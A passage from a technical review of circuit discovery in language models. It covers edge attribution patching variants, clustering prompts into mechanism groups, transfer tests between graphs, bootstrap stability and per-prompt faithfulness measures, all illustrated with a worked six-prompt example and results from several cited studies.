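Edges in a transformer are far from exchangeable. Greedy selection favours edges that lead into nodes already in the graph, and a scoring method can overrate the same irrelevant edge on every sample. An irrelevant variable in the theorem has no effect, while most edges in a language model probably have at least a small effect, so it is also unclear what counts as a false selection.

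Another problem with voting over single prompts is that the theorem concerns selections made from random halves of a dataset. A graph from one prompt shows what mattered on that prompt, so an edge's selection frequency measures how many prompts use it. An edge that is essential on 5% of prompts would fail a 90% vote even though it is real. Prompts from a few templates are also not independent draws from the whole task.

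Votes over pruning settings involve no sampling, because every setting uses the same scores from the same prompt. A wrong score is therefore wrong under all of them. Parekh acknowledges that his settings are fixed in advance and not exchangeable, and he claims no guarantee.

A researcher with saved per-prompt scores could follow the original procedure without running the model again. From 1,000 prompts, they would draw 500 at random, average the scores, keep the top 400 edges, and repeat this 100 times. This would satisfy the sampling scheme but not the exchangeability assumption. Positive and negative scores could also still cancel. With 500 prompts from each template, the signed mean of *b* would stay within about 0.05 of zero in 95% of the half-samples, far below the cutoff of 0.5. The bound limits only how many irrelevant edges are selected, so any number of relevant edges could still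 be missed.

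## Grouping prompts before combining their graphs

Edge *b* cancels out in the signed mean but reappears when the researcher averages each template separately. At a cutoff of 0.5, the three template A prompts give {*a*, *b*, *c*}, and the three template B prompts give {*a*, *b*, *d*, *e*}. Edge *b* has a mean of 0.8 in one group and −0.8 in the other. Edge *c* passes for template A and edge *d* for template B because their means no longer include the prompts on which they have no effect.

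A drawback of splitting is that each prompt counts for more in a smaller group. The mean of *e* doubles to 1.0, although its only nonzero score still comes from prompt 6. With noisy scores, halving the number of prompts raises the standard error of each mean by about 40%. Splitting therefore makes sense only if the groups differ, which a single combined graph may not show.

### One graph for two tasks

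Rai and colleagues tested this by mixing prompts from two tasks that they expected the model to handle differently. One was addition, such as "10 + 50 =". The other was entity binding, in which the prompt says which object is in which lettered box and ends with a question such as "Box D contains the". They scored the edges of Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct with EAP-IG on 600 prompts, averaged the scores and kept the top 5% of edges. They then measured faithfulness on 200 new prompts from each task:

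| Prompts used to find the graph | Faithfulness on arithmetic | Faithfulness on entity binding |
|---|---|---|
| Arithmetic | 0.92 | −0.17 |
| Entity binding | 0.12 | 0.60 |
| Half of each | 0.92 | 0.70 |

Each task's own graph fails on the other task, but the mixed graph works on both. It scores 0.10 higher on entity binding than the graph found on entity binding alone, but that gain probably means little, because resampling the test prompts could shift entity-binding scores in this model by 0.09 to 0.13. Someone who had only the mixed graph and its two scores would have no reason to suspect that it combined two mechanisms.

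Of the mixed graph's edges, 28% are in both separate graphs, 15% are only in the arithmetic graph, 55% are only in the entity-binding graph, and 2% are in neither. Averaging therefore acted much like a partial union, though it could not return the whole union because all three graphs have the same number of edges. The mixed graph contains 83% of the entity-binding graph but only 43% of the arithmetic graph, yet it is as faithful on arithmetic as the full arithmetic graph. Either the missing edges contributed little, or edges from the other task made up for them.

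Averaging behaves this way when the cutoff is a fixed number of edges. It halves the score of every edge that works on only one half of the prompts, whichever half that is, so these edges keep their order relative to each other and the strongest from both halves fill the budget. In the six-prompt example, the four largest signed means belong to *a*, *c*, *d* and *e*, so a budget of four includes both *c* and *d*, although no prompt uses both. Edges from a task with larger edge scores will fill more of the budget, which may be why so many came from entity binding.

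The pattern held for all ten combinations of model and task pair that Rai and colleagues tested with EAP-IG. Every half-and-half graph scored at least 0.46 on both of its tasks, while single-task graphs scored below 0.30 on the other task in 13 of 20 cases. In GPT-2 small, they paired IOI with sequence completion, where the model continues a repeated list of names. The sequence graph scored −0.47 on IOI, worse than having no circuit, but the half-and-half graph scored 0.63 on both tasks. Patching each edge directly, without gradients, gave the same pattern.

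A mixed graph can represent a task well even when fewer than half of the prompts come from that task. In GPT-2 small, when IOI prompts made up 30% of the mixture, the mixed graph was 88% as faithful on IOI as a graph found on IOI alone. At 40%, the two graphs were equally faithful.

Plain EAP gave less consistent results, with two exceptions among nine pairs. In one exception, arithmetic and entity binding in Llama, the mixed graph scored 0.71 on arithmetic but only 0.08 on entity binding, so it mostly represented arithmetic. Scoring each task separately would reveal this failure, but averaging the two scores would make the graph look mediocre on both. In the other exception, entity binding and IOI in Llama, each task's own graph already worked partly on the other task. Rai and colleagues conclude only that averaging can hide a mixture.

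### Variants of one task

A model can use different mechanisms even for prompts from a single task. To look for such differences, Rai and colleagues wrote 32 variants of four tasks. Some IOI variants had three names instead of two, used the passive voice, or replaced names with labels such as "Person X". Entity-binding variants changed the number of boxes or the position of the box in the question. The researchers found a graph for each variant and compared pairs of variants that differed in one respect.

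For a graph found on variant *i* and tested on variant *j*, they calculated:

shortfall = (faithfulness of *j*'s own graph on *j*) − (faithfulness of *i*'s graph on *j*)

To find out how large a shortfall could arise by chance, they resampled a variant's test prompts twice, compared the faithfulness of its own graph on the two samples, and repeated this 2,000 times. The 95th percentile of the differences was the variant's noise floor, with a median of 5.6 percentage points across variants. A transfer failed if the shortfall exceeded the larger of the two variants' noise floors. The results for three models were:

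| Task | Both graphs transfer | One transfers | Neither transfers |
|---|---|---|---|
| IOI | 3 | 14 | 4 |
| Entity binding | 28 | 70 | 3 |
| Arithmetic | 3 | 2 | 0 |
| Sequence completion | 9 | 0 | 0 |
| All 136 pairs | 43 | 86 | 7 |

Entity binding accounts for 101 of the 136 pairs, so the totals mostly reflect that task. The results include arithmetic for only one model, because the other two were not accurate enough at it.

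One-way transfer was the most common outcome. In Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, the graph for questions about the first of eight boxes scored only 0.27 on questions about the last box, compared with 0.93 for the last box's own graph. But the last box's graph scored 1.22 on questions about the first box, compared with 0.80 for the first box's own graph. One mechanism may contain the other, or the two may be distinct but share some parts.

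The score of 1.22 also shows a weakness in the criterion, which rejects graphs that score too low but not graphs that score too high. In the same model, the graph for lists of eight boxes scored 1.98 on lists of two. It passes, although it is as far from the full model's behaviour as a graph that scores 0.02. Some of the successful transfers might fail a test that penalized errors in both directions.

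Seven pairs showed no transfer in either direction. Three of them come from replacing the names in IOI with letter labels, which broke transfer in all three models. In GPT-2 small, the name graph scored 0.56 on letters, compared with 0.83 for the letter graph, and the letter graph scored 0.60 on names, compared with 0.73 for the name graph. Another pair is IOI with three people and IOI with an extra filler sentence, in Llama. The other three involve the last box in entity binding. At least one of these failures is marginal, with a shortfall of 5.9 points against a noise floor of 5.3.

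The tables also include the two name orders of the worked example. These are the faithfulness scores in GPT-2 small:

| Prompts used to find the graph | On template A | On template B |
|---|---|---|
| Template A | 0.59 | 0.52 |
| Template B | 0.55 | 0.85 |
| Both templates | 0.40 | 0.76 |

On template A, the graph found on both templates did worse than either template's own graph. On template B, it did worse than template B's graph. For mixed tasks, by contrast, the combined graph did about as well as the separate ones. The worse results here would be expected if some edges, like *b*, have opposite effects under the two name orders and cancel. When Rai and colleagues patched every edge directly, the combined graph again did worse on template A, scoring 0.57 compared with 0.87 for template A's own graph, but on template B it did no worse than template B's own graph.

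Even without cancellation, a graph could fit template A poorly because template A had little influence on the average. For every graph tested in GPT-2 small, the score on the combined prompts is almost the same as the score on template B, so template B seems to have most of the influence in that dataset.

### Sorting prompts by their edge scores

Researchers often won't know in advance which differences between prompts matter. Rai and colleagues therefore propose a workflow called Data-driven Circuit Discovery, which groups the prompts first and then finds a graph for each group by any existing method. Their version of the grouping step, DCD-Cluster, uses the edge scores themselves:

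1. Score every edge on every prompt with EAP-IG, and save the scores for each prompt.
2. For each prompt, keep the smallest set of edges that accounts for 99% of the summed sizes of the scores. Replace the scores of these edges with 1 and all others with 0.
3. Compress each prompt's list of ones and zeros to 20 numbers with principal component analysis, which finds the directions in which the prompts differ most. The full list has tens of thousands of entries for GPT-2 small and about a million for Llama.
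4. Choose the number of groups, *K*.
5. Divide the prompts with *k*-means, which assigns each prompt to the group with the nearest average, recalculates the averages, and repeats until the groups stop changing.
6. Run ordinary circuit discovery on each group.

In the worked example, step 2 keeps {*a*, *b*, *c*, *f*} on prompts 1 to 3, {*a*, *b*, *d*, *f*} on prompts 4 and 5, and {*a*, *b*, *d*, *e*, *f*} on prompt 6. The best division into two groups follows the templates. With three groups, prompt 6 forms its own group because of its unusual name, and *e* no longer affects the graph for prompts 4 and 5.

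The method can separate the templates because of *c* and *d*. If the templates had differed only in the sign of *b*, step 2 would have produced the same list for every prompt from either template, apart from *e*, and hidden the difference that grouping is meant to reveal. Rai and colleagues report similar results without this step, so it may have made little difference on their data.

Choosing *K* is harder. More groups always fit the prompts more closely, even if the prompts have no natural groups, so Rai and colleagues used the gap statistic, which compares the fit with that for random data. Write *W*(*K*) for the spread of the prompts around their group averages. Then:

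gap(*K*) = average of log *W*(*K*) over random datasets − log *W*(*K*) for the real prompts

A large gap means that the real prompts form tighter groups than random points spread evenly over the same range. The researchers generated 20 random datasets, tried values of *K* from 2 to 20, and took the smallest *K* for which

gap(*K*) ≥ gap(*K* + 1) − *s*(*K* + 1)

where *s* is a standard error that reflects the variation between the random datasets. The rule stops adding groups once another one brings no clear improvement.

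They first applied the method to mixtures of two to four tasks, with about 1,000 prompts per model. It produced seven groups in GPT-2 small, seven in Qwen and eleven in Llama, and every group contained prompts from only one task. In GPT-2 small, graphs from IOI groups were faithful on IOI prompts but had faithfulness close to zero on nearly all sequence prompts, and the reverse was true for sequence groups. Graphs from random groups of the same sizes worked on both tasks, as mixed graphs do.

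The number of groups varies with the clustering method, so it is not a count of mechanisms. The GPT-2 mixture had two tasks and six variants, but DCD-Cluster returned seven groups, and other methods returned between six and twelve. For Qwen, the range was seven to thirteen.

Within a single task, the gap statistic split the prompts into too many groups, with a median of ten for datasets that had only two or three variants. Rai and colleagues therefore set *K* to the known number of variants, which they acknowledge a researcher would not normally have. The results show how well the method can sort prompts when given the right number of groups. Choosing that number automatically remains an open problem.

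With this help, DCD-Cluster separated the variants in all seven pairs for which neither graph transferred. All the IOI prompts and 87% to 99% of the entity-binding prompts fell into groups dominated by one variant, compared with 50% under random assignment. The graphs built from these groups separated the variants less clearly. In four of the seven pairs, different graphs covered different variants, and a fifth pair showed a weaker version of this pattern. Random groups produced the pattern in two of the seven. For pairs whose graphs transferred in one or both directions, DCD-Cluster was not consistently better than random groups.

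The method therefore works best where the differences are largest. It also depends on the per-prompt scores, so if EAP-IG makes the same kind of error on all prompts with a certain wording, the method may group those prompts together. Rai and colleagues regard the groups as hypotheses about mechanisms. A person still has to work out what the prompts in a group have in common, and there is no settled way to decide which group's graph applies to a new prompt.

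### Families of graphs for one task

Franco and colleagues found groups of prompts with a different method, ACC++, which needs neither corrupted prompts nor averages. It starts with components that directly affect the answer. To explain why each attention head among them attends from one token to another, it splits the output of every earlier component along the directions in which the head compares tokens, estimates how much each piece contributes to the attention, and removes the strongest pieces until the attention falls below a threshold. The removed pieces become edges, and the method repeats the process for the earlier heads that supplied them.

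Each edge therefore records a component and the direction that carried its signal. Two graphs with the same heads can still differ if the heads communicate different information. Franco and colleagues measured the distance between two prompts' graphs as 1 minus their Jaccard index, counting an edge as shared only if the direction also matched. They then built a tree by repeatedly merging the closest prompts or groups. The researcher doesn't have to choose the number of groups in advance, but still has to decide where to cut the tree.

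This is how they found that IOI graphs group by name order in GPT-2 small but by wording in Pythia-160M. DCD-Cluster gives some independent support for the GPT-2 small result, since it put most prompts with one name order (template A) in one group and most prompts with the other (template B) in another. In Qwen and Llama, it put both name orders in the same group, so the split seems to come from GPT-2 small rather than from the task.

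Franco and colleagues also traced IOI prompts in English, Spanish, French and Portuguese in mGPT, a multilingual model. The graphs divided first by name order, then by language within each order. The model used many of the same components for all four languages, but often with different signals. Comparing signals therefore separates languages that a comparison of heads alone could group together.

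The distances between languages correlated with differences in syntax (0.83) and ancestry (0.88), and the values were similar in Gemma 2 2B. Franco and colleagues treat this result as suggestive because four languages give only six pairs.

Wu and colleagues found a sharper division in subject–verb agreement, where the model has to continue with a singular or plural verb. They took 1,000 sentences in different templates and found a separate graph for each in GPT-2 small, using CEAP, their modified version of EAP-IG. They then compared every pair of graphs and identified two groups of templates. Graphs overlapped substantially within each group but shared almost no edges across groups. Noise in single-prompt graphs can't easily explain this division, since it would also reduce the overlap within each group.

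The division may come partly from where the corrupted prompts differ from the clean ones. In some templates, such as "The teachers the parent", they differ in the last noun, so the information about grammatical number is already at the position where the model predicts the verb. In others, such as "The senators like to watch television shows and", they differ much earlier, and attention heads have to carry the information forward. A researcher could test this conjecture by comparing templates that differ only in the position of the changed noun.

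The two sentences just quoted are also the ones Wu and colleagues used to test what happens when a graph from one prompt runs on another. They measured the probability of the right verb forms minus that of the wrong ones:

| Prompt | Full model | Its own graph | The other prompt's graph |
|---|---|---|---|
| Senators | 0.353 | 0.336 | 0.257 |
| Teachers | 0.120 | 0.072 | −0.224 |

The graphs had 712 and 754 edges, with a Jaccard index of 0.13. The teachers graph preserved most of the effect on the senators prompt, but the senators graph made the model prefer the wrong verb on the teachers prompt. This is one pair of prompts, chosen as an illustration, so it can't show how often graphs from one group fail on the other group's prompts.

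Wu and colleagues conclude that a comprehensive graph of a task may be unattainable, because people can express a task in an unlimited number of templates. The evidence for this is mixed, since all those templates could share a limited number of mechanisms, and the templates in this experiment fell into only two clearly separated groups. But their warning about interventions is well founded, because a researcher who changes edges in a task-level graph can't assume the change will have the same effect on a template outside the dataset.

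They also checked whether models trained to have very few nonzero weights use the same circuit for more templates. On a Python task that requires closing a string with the right kind of quotation mark, circuits for different templates had an average Jaccard index of 0.31 in a sparse model and 0.37 in a dense model with similar test loss. Among the sparse models, overlap between templates increased as the number of nonzero weights fell, but overlap between different tasks increased by a comparable amount. The extra overlap may therefore mean that the same components are used for more unrelated tasks, not that the model has merged its mechanisms.

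### Different edges, same behaviour

Two graphs with low overlap can still do the same thing. In Llama, the graph for addition in numerals and the graph for addition in words had a Jaccard index of only 0.35, and DCD-Cluster separated the two kinds of prompt exactly. Yet either graph could replace the other with a loss of no more than about three percentage points. On word problems, the numeral graph scored 1.00 and the word graph 0.97. On numeral problems, the word graph scored 0.90 and the numeral graph 0.93.

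The name and letter graphs for IOI in GPT-2 small had a similar index, 0.30, but failed on each other's prompts. A researcher could not have predicted from the two indices alone which pair would transfer. Across all the pairs Rai and colleagues tested, the median index was 0.54 when both graphs transferred, 0.55 when one did, and 0.45 when neither did. Even graphs from two halves of the same variant had an index of only 0.58, and therefore much of the difference between any two graphs comes from the choice of prompts.

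Bayat Makou and colleagues also found that circuits could differ in structure but behave similarly. They used ACDC to build 75 circuits for the copying task from prompts grouped into bands by how common their words were. Circuits from different bands overlapped slightly less than circuits from the same band, but they still worked on each other's prompts. Most edges specific to a band were also dispensable. A core of edges shared by most bands recovered at least 99% of the circuits' performance in every model larger than 70 million parameters.

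The core comes from a vote over groups instead of single prompts, so a band with many prompts has no more influence than one with few. The vote also removes edges that only just passed ACDC's threshold in one band, which are likely to appear in some runs and not others anyway.

These results do not contradict those for entity binding and IOI. The copying prompts all had the same layout and differed only in their words, so there was little to make the model switch to another mechanism. It is unclear whether the finding extends to larger models or other tasks. The 99% figure is also relative to the circuits, so the core lacks anything that every circuit missed.

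The result of a transfer test also depends on how much of the model it restores. Suppose a graph contains one edge from a head to an MLP block. An edge-level test restores only that connection and leaves the head's other connections corrupted. A source-level test restores the head's whole output, including connections that aren't in the graph, so it gives the same score to two graphs with the same source nodes but different edges. It can show that the groups use the same components, but showing that different edges are interchangeable requires an edge-level test.

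### Running each group's graph on the other groups

The way to tell a real difference from an apparent one is to run every group's graph on new prompts from every group. In the worked example, if the six edges account for the whole effect and their effects are additive, the results are:

| Graph | Faithfulness on template A | Faithfulness on template B |
|---|---|---|
| Template A's graph {*a*, *b*, *c*} | 0.89 | 0.02 |
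| Template B's graph {*a*, *b*, *d*, *e*} | 0.60 | 0.85 |
| Union {*a*, *b*, *c*, *d*, *e*} | 0.89 | 0.85 |

The union does as well on each template as the template's own graph, so only the other two rows show that *c* and *d* belong to different prompts. Template A's graph recovers almost none of the effect on template B, because it lacks *d* and *e* and the negative effect of *b* nearly cancels the positive effect of *a*. Template B's graph recovers more than half of the effect on template A through *a* and *b*, but it lacks *c*.

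If both graphs transfer, their differences don't matter much for the behaviour, and one graph may be enough for both groups. If neither transfers, the researcher should keep them separate. If only one transfers, the result is harder to interpret, because that graph may contain both groups' mechanisms. Removing the edges it doesn't share with the other graph and testing again would show whether the shared edges are enough.

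A graph's failure on another group is informative only if the graph works on its own group. With plain EAP, six of the seven IOI graphs that Rai and colleagues found in GPT-2 small scored below 0.3 on their own variant, so their failures on other variants can't show whether the mechanisms differ. Randomly splitting one group and testing each half's graph on the other half measures the loss that occurs even without a difference between groups. The test also needs a pair of tasks between which transfer should fail, such as arithmetic and entity binding, to show that it can detect a failure.

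Rai and colleagues caution that when a model is much less accurate on one prompt variant, a drop in faithfulness may reflect the difficulty of those prompts rather than a change of mechanism. GPT-2 small, for example, gets 99% of ordinary IOI prompts right but only 61% of those with three people.

Any two graphs will also pass the test if they are large enough, because the full model transfers to every group. In Llama, 5% of the edges is about 50,000, which could easily include more than one mechanism. Repeating the test at several sizes would show whether two graphs transfer because the two groups rely on the same edges or only because each graph is large enough to include what the other group needs.

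## Testing the combined graph

Transfer tests compare graphs from different groups of prompts, but a single combined graph should also be tested on its own. It makes sense to check first whether the same procedure returns the same graph from slightly different data, because the later tests need more runs of the model.

In the six-prompt example, keeping every edge with a signed mean of at least 0.33 gives {*a*, *c*, *d*, *e*}. A faithfulness target of 85% gave the same graph earlier, so the result looks reasonable.

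### Resampling the prompts

The standard way to vary the data is the bootstrap, which resamples the dataset with replacement. Nikankin and colleagues used it to filter edges. Here the researcher resamples datasets of the original size, builds a whole graph from each, and compares the graphs. A researcher who saved the per-prompt scores can do this without running the model again.

In the example, edge *a* appears in every resampled graph. Edges *c*, *d* and *e* each appear in about two thirds of them, and *b*, which the original graph lacks, appears in 22%. Only 22% of resamples reproduce the original graph, {*a*, *c*, *d*, *e*}, exactly, and the average Jaccard index between pairs of resampled graphs is 0.60.

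Most of this instability comes from changes in the mix of templates. Edge *c* passes the cutoff only if at least three of the six draws come from template A, and *d* only if at least three come from template B, so both are in the graph only when the split is even. If the researcher instead always draws three prompts from each template, *c* and *d* are always in the graph, only *e* varies, and the average index rises to 0.90. A large difference between the two resampling methods shows that the graph depends on the proportions of templates in the dataset, which the researcher chose.

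Edge *b* never appears under the second kind of resampling, because its scores cancel exactly each time. A mistake can therefore be perfectly stable.

Méloux and colleagues ran this test on real models. They drew 100 bootstrap datasets for each combination of model and task, found a circuit for each dataset with EAP-IG, and compared every pair of circuits. The average Jaccard indices were:

| Model | Greater-Than | IOI | Subject–verb agreement |
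|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 small | not reported | 0.67 | 1.00 |
| Llama-3.2-1B | 0.42 | 0.39 | 0.66 |
| Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct | 0.33 | 0.34 | 0.69 |

The Jaccard index averaged 0.56 overall. Two graphs of equal size with a Jaccard index of *J* share a fraction 2*J*/(1 + *J*) of their edges, so an index of 0.56 means about 72% of the edges in one circuit are also in the other. The perfect score is less impressive because the paper elsewhere lists that circuit as having a single edge. Without that circuit, the average is 0.50.

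Méloux and colleagues tentatively propose that researchers call a circuit stable only if its average index is above 0.8 over at least 100 resamples. At an index of 0.8, two circuits share about 89% of their edges. Only the one-edge circuit meets this standard.

Circuits vary this much partly because edge scores vary between prompts. Scores estimated with edge attribution patching often vary by more than their mean. Suppose two edges have independent scores with true means of 0.50 and 0.45, and each score's standard deviation equals its mean. Averaging over 100 prompts puts the edges in the wrong order 23% of the time, and averaging over 1,000 prompts does so 1% of the time. A ranking of 32,491 edges contains many pairs much closer than this, so some edges near the cutoff will keep changing places however many prompts the researcher adds.

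Such changes may be harmless, because the Jaccard index counts a strong edge and a marginal one equally. Méloux and colleagues acknowledge that a weighted measure might reveal a stable core with a changing periphery. The result is bad if strong edges appear in some resampled circuits but not others, or if the circuits fall into separate clusters. The distribution of indices for GPT-2 small sometimes had more than one peak, which could mean that several different circuits satisfy the selection procedure or that a few borderline edges tend to be included or excluded together.

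The circuits were more similar when the researchers drew new datasets from the same generator (0.79) or reworded the prompts (0.80). The researchers suggest that the general mechanism is more robust to such changes than individual edges are to sampling noise. But for IOI in Llama-3.2-1B, circuits from bootstrap datasets gave a different output from the full model on 66% of prompts, compared with 15% for circuits from new datasets. This large difference suggests that the experiments differed in more than the resampling method, which makes the two sets of indices hard to compare.

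A stable circuit can also be unfaithful to the model. The two Llama models had above-average stability indices on subject–verb agreement, but their circuits disagreed with the full models on 75% to 80% of prompts.

### Changing the settings

The next check is to keep the prompts fixed and vary the researcher's choices. Méloux and colleagues tried seven configurations of edge attribution patching and its variants. Their most striking result was for Greater-Than in Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct, where the circuit found by summing the scores and the circuit found by taking their median had a Jaccard index of 0.086.

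This figure overstates the effect of the median. The two configurations also used different patching methods, with one replacing activations with their average and the other with their values on the corrupted prompt. The circuits shared three edges, but because one had 28 edges and the other had 10, the index could not have exceeded 0.36 even if the larger circuit had contained all of the smaller one.

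The paper's tables also allow a comparison of the sum and the median with the patching method held fixed:

| Model | Task | Edges with sum | Edges with median | Jaccard index |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 small | IOI | 20 | 20 | 1.00 |
| GPT-2 small | Subject–verb agreement | 1 | 1 | 1.00 |
| Llama-3.2-1B | IOI | 7 | 11 | 0.39 |
| Llama-3.2-1B | Subject–verb agreement | 26 | 24 | 0.92 |
| Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct | IOI | 7 | 6 | 0.18 |
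| Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct | Subject–verb agreement | 25 | 21 | 0.84 |

Choosing between the sum and the median made little difference in four cases but a large difference for IOI in both Llama models. Those IOI circuits had only 6 to 11 edges, so substituting a few lowered the index sharply. They also disagreed with the full model on 65% to 69% of prompts, which suggests that neither method produced an adequate circuit. A researcher who gets a result like this should improve the circuit before comparing combination rules.

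Another setting to vary is how the prompts are corrupted. In one experiment, Méloux and colleagues added random noise to the token embeddings at nine strengths from 0.01 to 5. In GPT-2 small, the overlap between circuits varied most at a strength of about 0.2. A circuit that appears at only one strength may reflect the corruption more than the task.

### Conductance scores

Better scores can remove some of the instability. Wu and colleagues designed CEAP, short for conductance-based edge attribution patching, to correct a flaw in EAP-IG. Both methods move the input from the corrupted prompt to the clean one in small steps. At step *j*, let Δ*z*(*j*) be the change in what the edge carries and *g*(*j*) the gradient of the metric. The two scores are then:

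- EAP-IG: (total of Δ*z*(*j*)) · (average of *g*(*j*))
- CEAP: Σⱼ *g*(*j*) · Δ*z*(*j*)

EAP-IG gives every step's gradient the same weight, even if the edge's value hardly changed during that step. CEAP weights each gradient by the change that took place there, a quantity known as conductance. An example adapted from the paper's proof shows how this can change a ranking:

| Edge | Changes in three steps | Gradients | True effect | EAP-IG | CEAP |
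|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| First | ⅓, 1, ⅓ | 1, 0, 1 | 0.67 | 1.11 | 0.67 |
| Second | 1, 1, 1 | ⅓, ⅓, ⅓ | 1 | 1 | 1 |

The first edge changes most during the middle step, when the metric does not respond to it. EAP-IG multiplies the total change of 5/3 by the average gradient of 2/3 and ranks this edge first, although patching the second edge would have a larger effect. (The paper prints both EAP-IG scores three times too large, which does not alter their order.)

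Wu and colleagues prove that conductance ranks edges correctly when their effects on the metric are additive. Effects in a transformer interact, so the proof doesn't apply to transformers.

The CEAP paper tests stability by drawing four subsets of 1,000 prompts from about 10,000 per task. It finds a circuit for each subset at a range of sizes, which gives six pairwise Jaccard indices per size, and repeats this for each template separately. The experiments cover IOI, Greater-Than and subject–verb agreement in four models, the largest with 2.8 billion parameters. The paper describes CEAP's overlaps as "higher than, or at least on par with" those of EAP-IG. It plots the results but reports no average gain, so it is hard to say how much of the instability CEAP removes.

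CEAP was not consistently more faithful. In GPT-2 XL, it did better on nearly all subject–verb templates, but the results for the other two tasks were inconclusive. Wu and colleagues plausibly suggest that the results were mixed because patching the excluded edges moves the model's activations away from the path along which the method computed its scores.

The remedy is therefore partial. Both methods used 200 steps, so the comparison favours neither, but 200 steps take more compute than the five that Hanna and colleagues found sufficient for EAP-IG. Each test stayed within one template, so the tests don't address the instability that comes from mixing templates.

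### Faithfulness on each prompt

Once a graph is reasonably stable, the researcher can test whether it reproduces the model's behaviour, using prompts that played no part in building it. The average faithfulness of {*a*, *c*, *d*, *e*} concealed large errors on prompts 1 and 4. Under the same assumption of additive effects, the results on all six original prompts are:

| Prompt | Template | Full model's effect | Graph's effect | Faithfulness | Gap |
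|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | A | 2.8 | 1.7 | 61% | −1.1 |
| 2 | A | 2.7 | 1.6 | 59% | −1.1 |
| 3 | A | 2.8 | 1.7 | 61% | −1.1 |
| 4 | B | 1.0 | 1.5 | 150% | +0.5 |
| 5 | B | 1.1 | 1.6 | 145% | +0.5 |
| 6 | B | 4.0 | 4.5 | 113% | +0.5 |
| Average | | 2.4 | 2.1 | | −0.3 |

An effect here is the logit difference on the clean prompt minus the logit difference on the corrupted prompt. Dividing the average effects gives the earlier figure of 87.5%. Averaging the six percentages instead gives 98%. That looks even better, but the graph falls short by about 40 points on every template A prompt and overshoots on every template B prompt.

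Both figures look good because errors in opposite directions cancel. Averaging each prompt's absolute error prevents this and gives an average distance of 38 points from 100%.

Wu and colleagues use a measure of this kind, called unfaithfulness, which is the distance between faithfulness and 1. With *Q*(*i*) for the full model's effect on prompt *i* and *Q*′(*i*) for the graph's effect, there are two ways to calculate it for a dataset:

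- from the averages: | 1 − Σᵢ *Q*′(*i*) / Σᵢ *Q*(*i*) |
- from single prompts: (1/*n*) Σᵢ | 1 − *Q*′(*i*)/*Q*(*i*) |

In the example, the first gives 0.125 and the second 0.38. The distinction goes back to Miller, Chughtai and Saunders (2024), who, according to Wu and colleagues, noticed that a circuit can be faithful over a dataset while its scores on single prompts vary widely. Both Wang and colleagues and Hanna and colleagues divide the averages, so their results can look good for the same reason the 87.5% does.

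### Division by a small effect

Wu and colleagues nevertheless prefer the first measure, mainly because the second can become extremely large when the full model's effect is close to zero.

Suppose a seventh prompt has an effect of only 0.05 in the full model and 0.35 in the graph. Its faithfulness is 700%, although the gap of 0.3 is smaller than on any other prompt. Adding it raises the average unfaithfulness from 0.38 to 1.18, while the measure based on averages falls only from 0.125 to 0.10.

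The same thing happens in real models. On one subject–verb prompt in GPT-2 small, a circuit of 31 edges had an unfaithfulness of 0.27, but a larger circuit had an unfaithfulness of about 80. Wu and colleagues had found both circuits from that prompt alone, so averaging over other prompts could not be the cause. Across prompts, unfaithfulness tended to be worst where the model's effect was small, but the gap before dividing by that effect tended to be larger where the effect was large. Both patterns held up well across the templates of three tasks in GPT-2 small and Pythia-160M.

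They also found that the scores are distributed differently on these prompts. When the model's effect is large, most of the increase comes from the strongest edges, while the weak edges change little. When the effect is small, the weak edges make up more of the total score, so a circuit with a fixed number of edges leaves out more of it.

Wu and colleagues conclude that the variation between prompts is largely benign. That is a good reason not to worry about a prompt like the seventh, but it doesn't justify ignoring the error on prompts 1 to 3, where the full model's effect is large and the graph misses 1.1 of it. Their account also implies that a fixed-size circuit is less complete on prompts where the model responds weakly, even if the missing effect is small in absolute terms.

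They also argue that circuit discovery averages edge scores, so a measure of the averages matches what the method is meant to explain. This is true, but a researcher who wants to know how the model handles individual prompts has to check what the averaging may have lost.

A compromise is to average the sizes of the gaps and divide only at the end:

average relative gap = Σᵢ | *Q*′(*i*) − *Q*(*i*) | / Σᵢ | *Q*(*i*) |

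For the six prompts this is 4.8/14.4, or 33%, and adding the seventh prompt raises it only to 35%. Opposite errors cannot cancel in this measure, and no single small effect can dominate it. Plotting each prompt's gap against the model's effect adds detail. A few extreme ratios where the effect is small are probably artefacts of division, while large gaps where the effect is large are failures of the graph.

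Two measures avoid division but have other problems. Méloux and colleagues use circuit error, the share of prompts on which the circuit's output differs from the model's. This measure cannot detect a graph that gives the same answer as the model but with half the logit difference. KL divergence would detect it, but Wu and colleagues got infinite values for Pythia-160M because rounding had turned some very small probabilities into zeros.

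### The worst prompts

The next step is to sort the prompts by the size of the gap and read those with the largest gaps to see whether they have something in common. In the example, the three worst prompts are all from template A, and the graph falls short by the same 1.1 on each. This suggests that the graph is missing a mechanism, and looking at those prompts' own scores would reveal edge *b*. If the worst prompts had nothing in common, noise would be a more likely explanation.

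The 95th percentile gap is a better summary than the single worst gap, which can only grow as the researcher tests more prompts and is therefore harder to compare between studies. A random sample may miss rare failures. If the graph fails on 1% of prompts, a sample of 100 contains at least one failure only 63% of the time. If a sample of *n* prompts contains no failures, the true failure rate could still be as high as about 3/*n* at 95% confidence, or 1.5% for 200 prompts.

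A researcher who needs a stronger claim can search for failures by trying unusual names, templates missing from the original dataset, or prompts on which the full model assigns its answer a high probability but the graph does not. If the search finds failures on ordinary prompts of the task, the graph does not describe the whole task, even if its average score is high.

The choice of circuit size can also make the result on a single prompt look better than it should. Faithfulness on one prompt may rise and fall repeatedly as edges are added, as it did on the subject–verb prompt above. Wu and colleagues therefore calculate a "pessimistic" unfaithfulness, the highest value at the chosen size or any larger size they tested. A circuit that did well at 31 edges by luck would score poorly on this measure.

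Interventions need the same prompt-by-prompt check, because using the graph to steer the model can improve the average result while making some prompts worse. With four prompts from template A and two from template B, doubling the effect of *b* would raise the average logit difference by 0.27 but lower it by 0.8 on each template B prompt.

### Overlap by chance

Stability and similarity figures mean little without knowing what chance would produce. If two graphs each contain a random share *q* of the edges, they have on average *q*² of all edges in common, and 2*q* − *q*² are in at least one of them. Their Jaccard index is therefore about:

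chance index ≈ *q* / (2 − *q*)

| Share of edges in each graph | Chance index |
|---|---|
| 1% | 0.005 |
| 5% | 0.03 |
| 10% | 0.05 |
| 50% | 0.33 |
| 80% | 0.67 |

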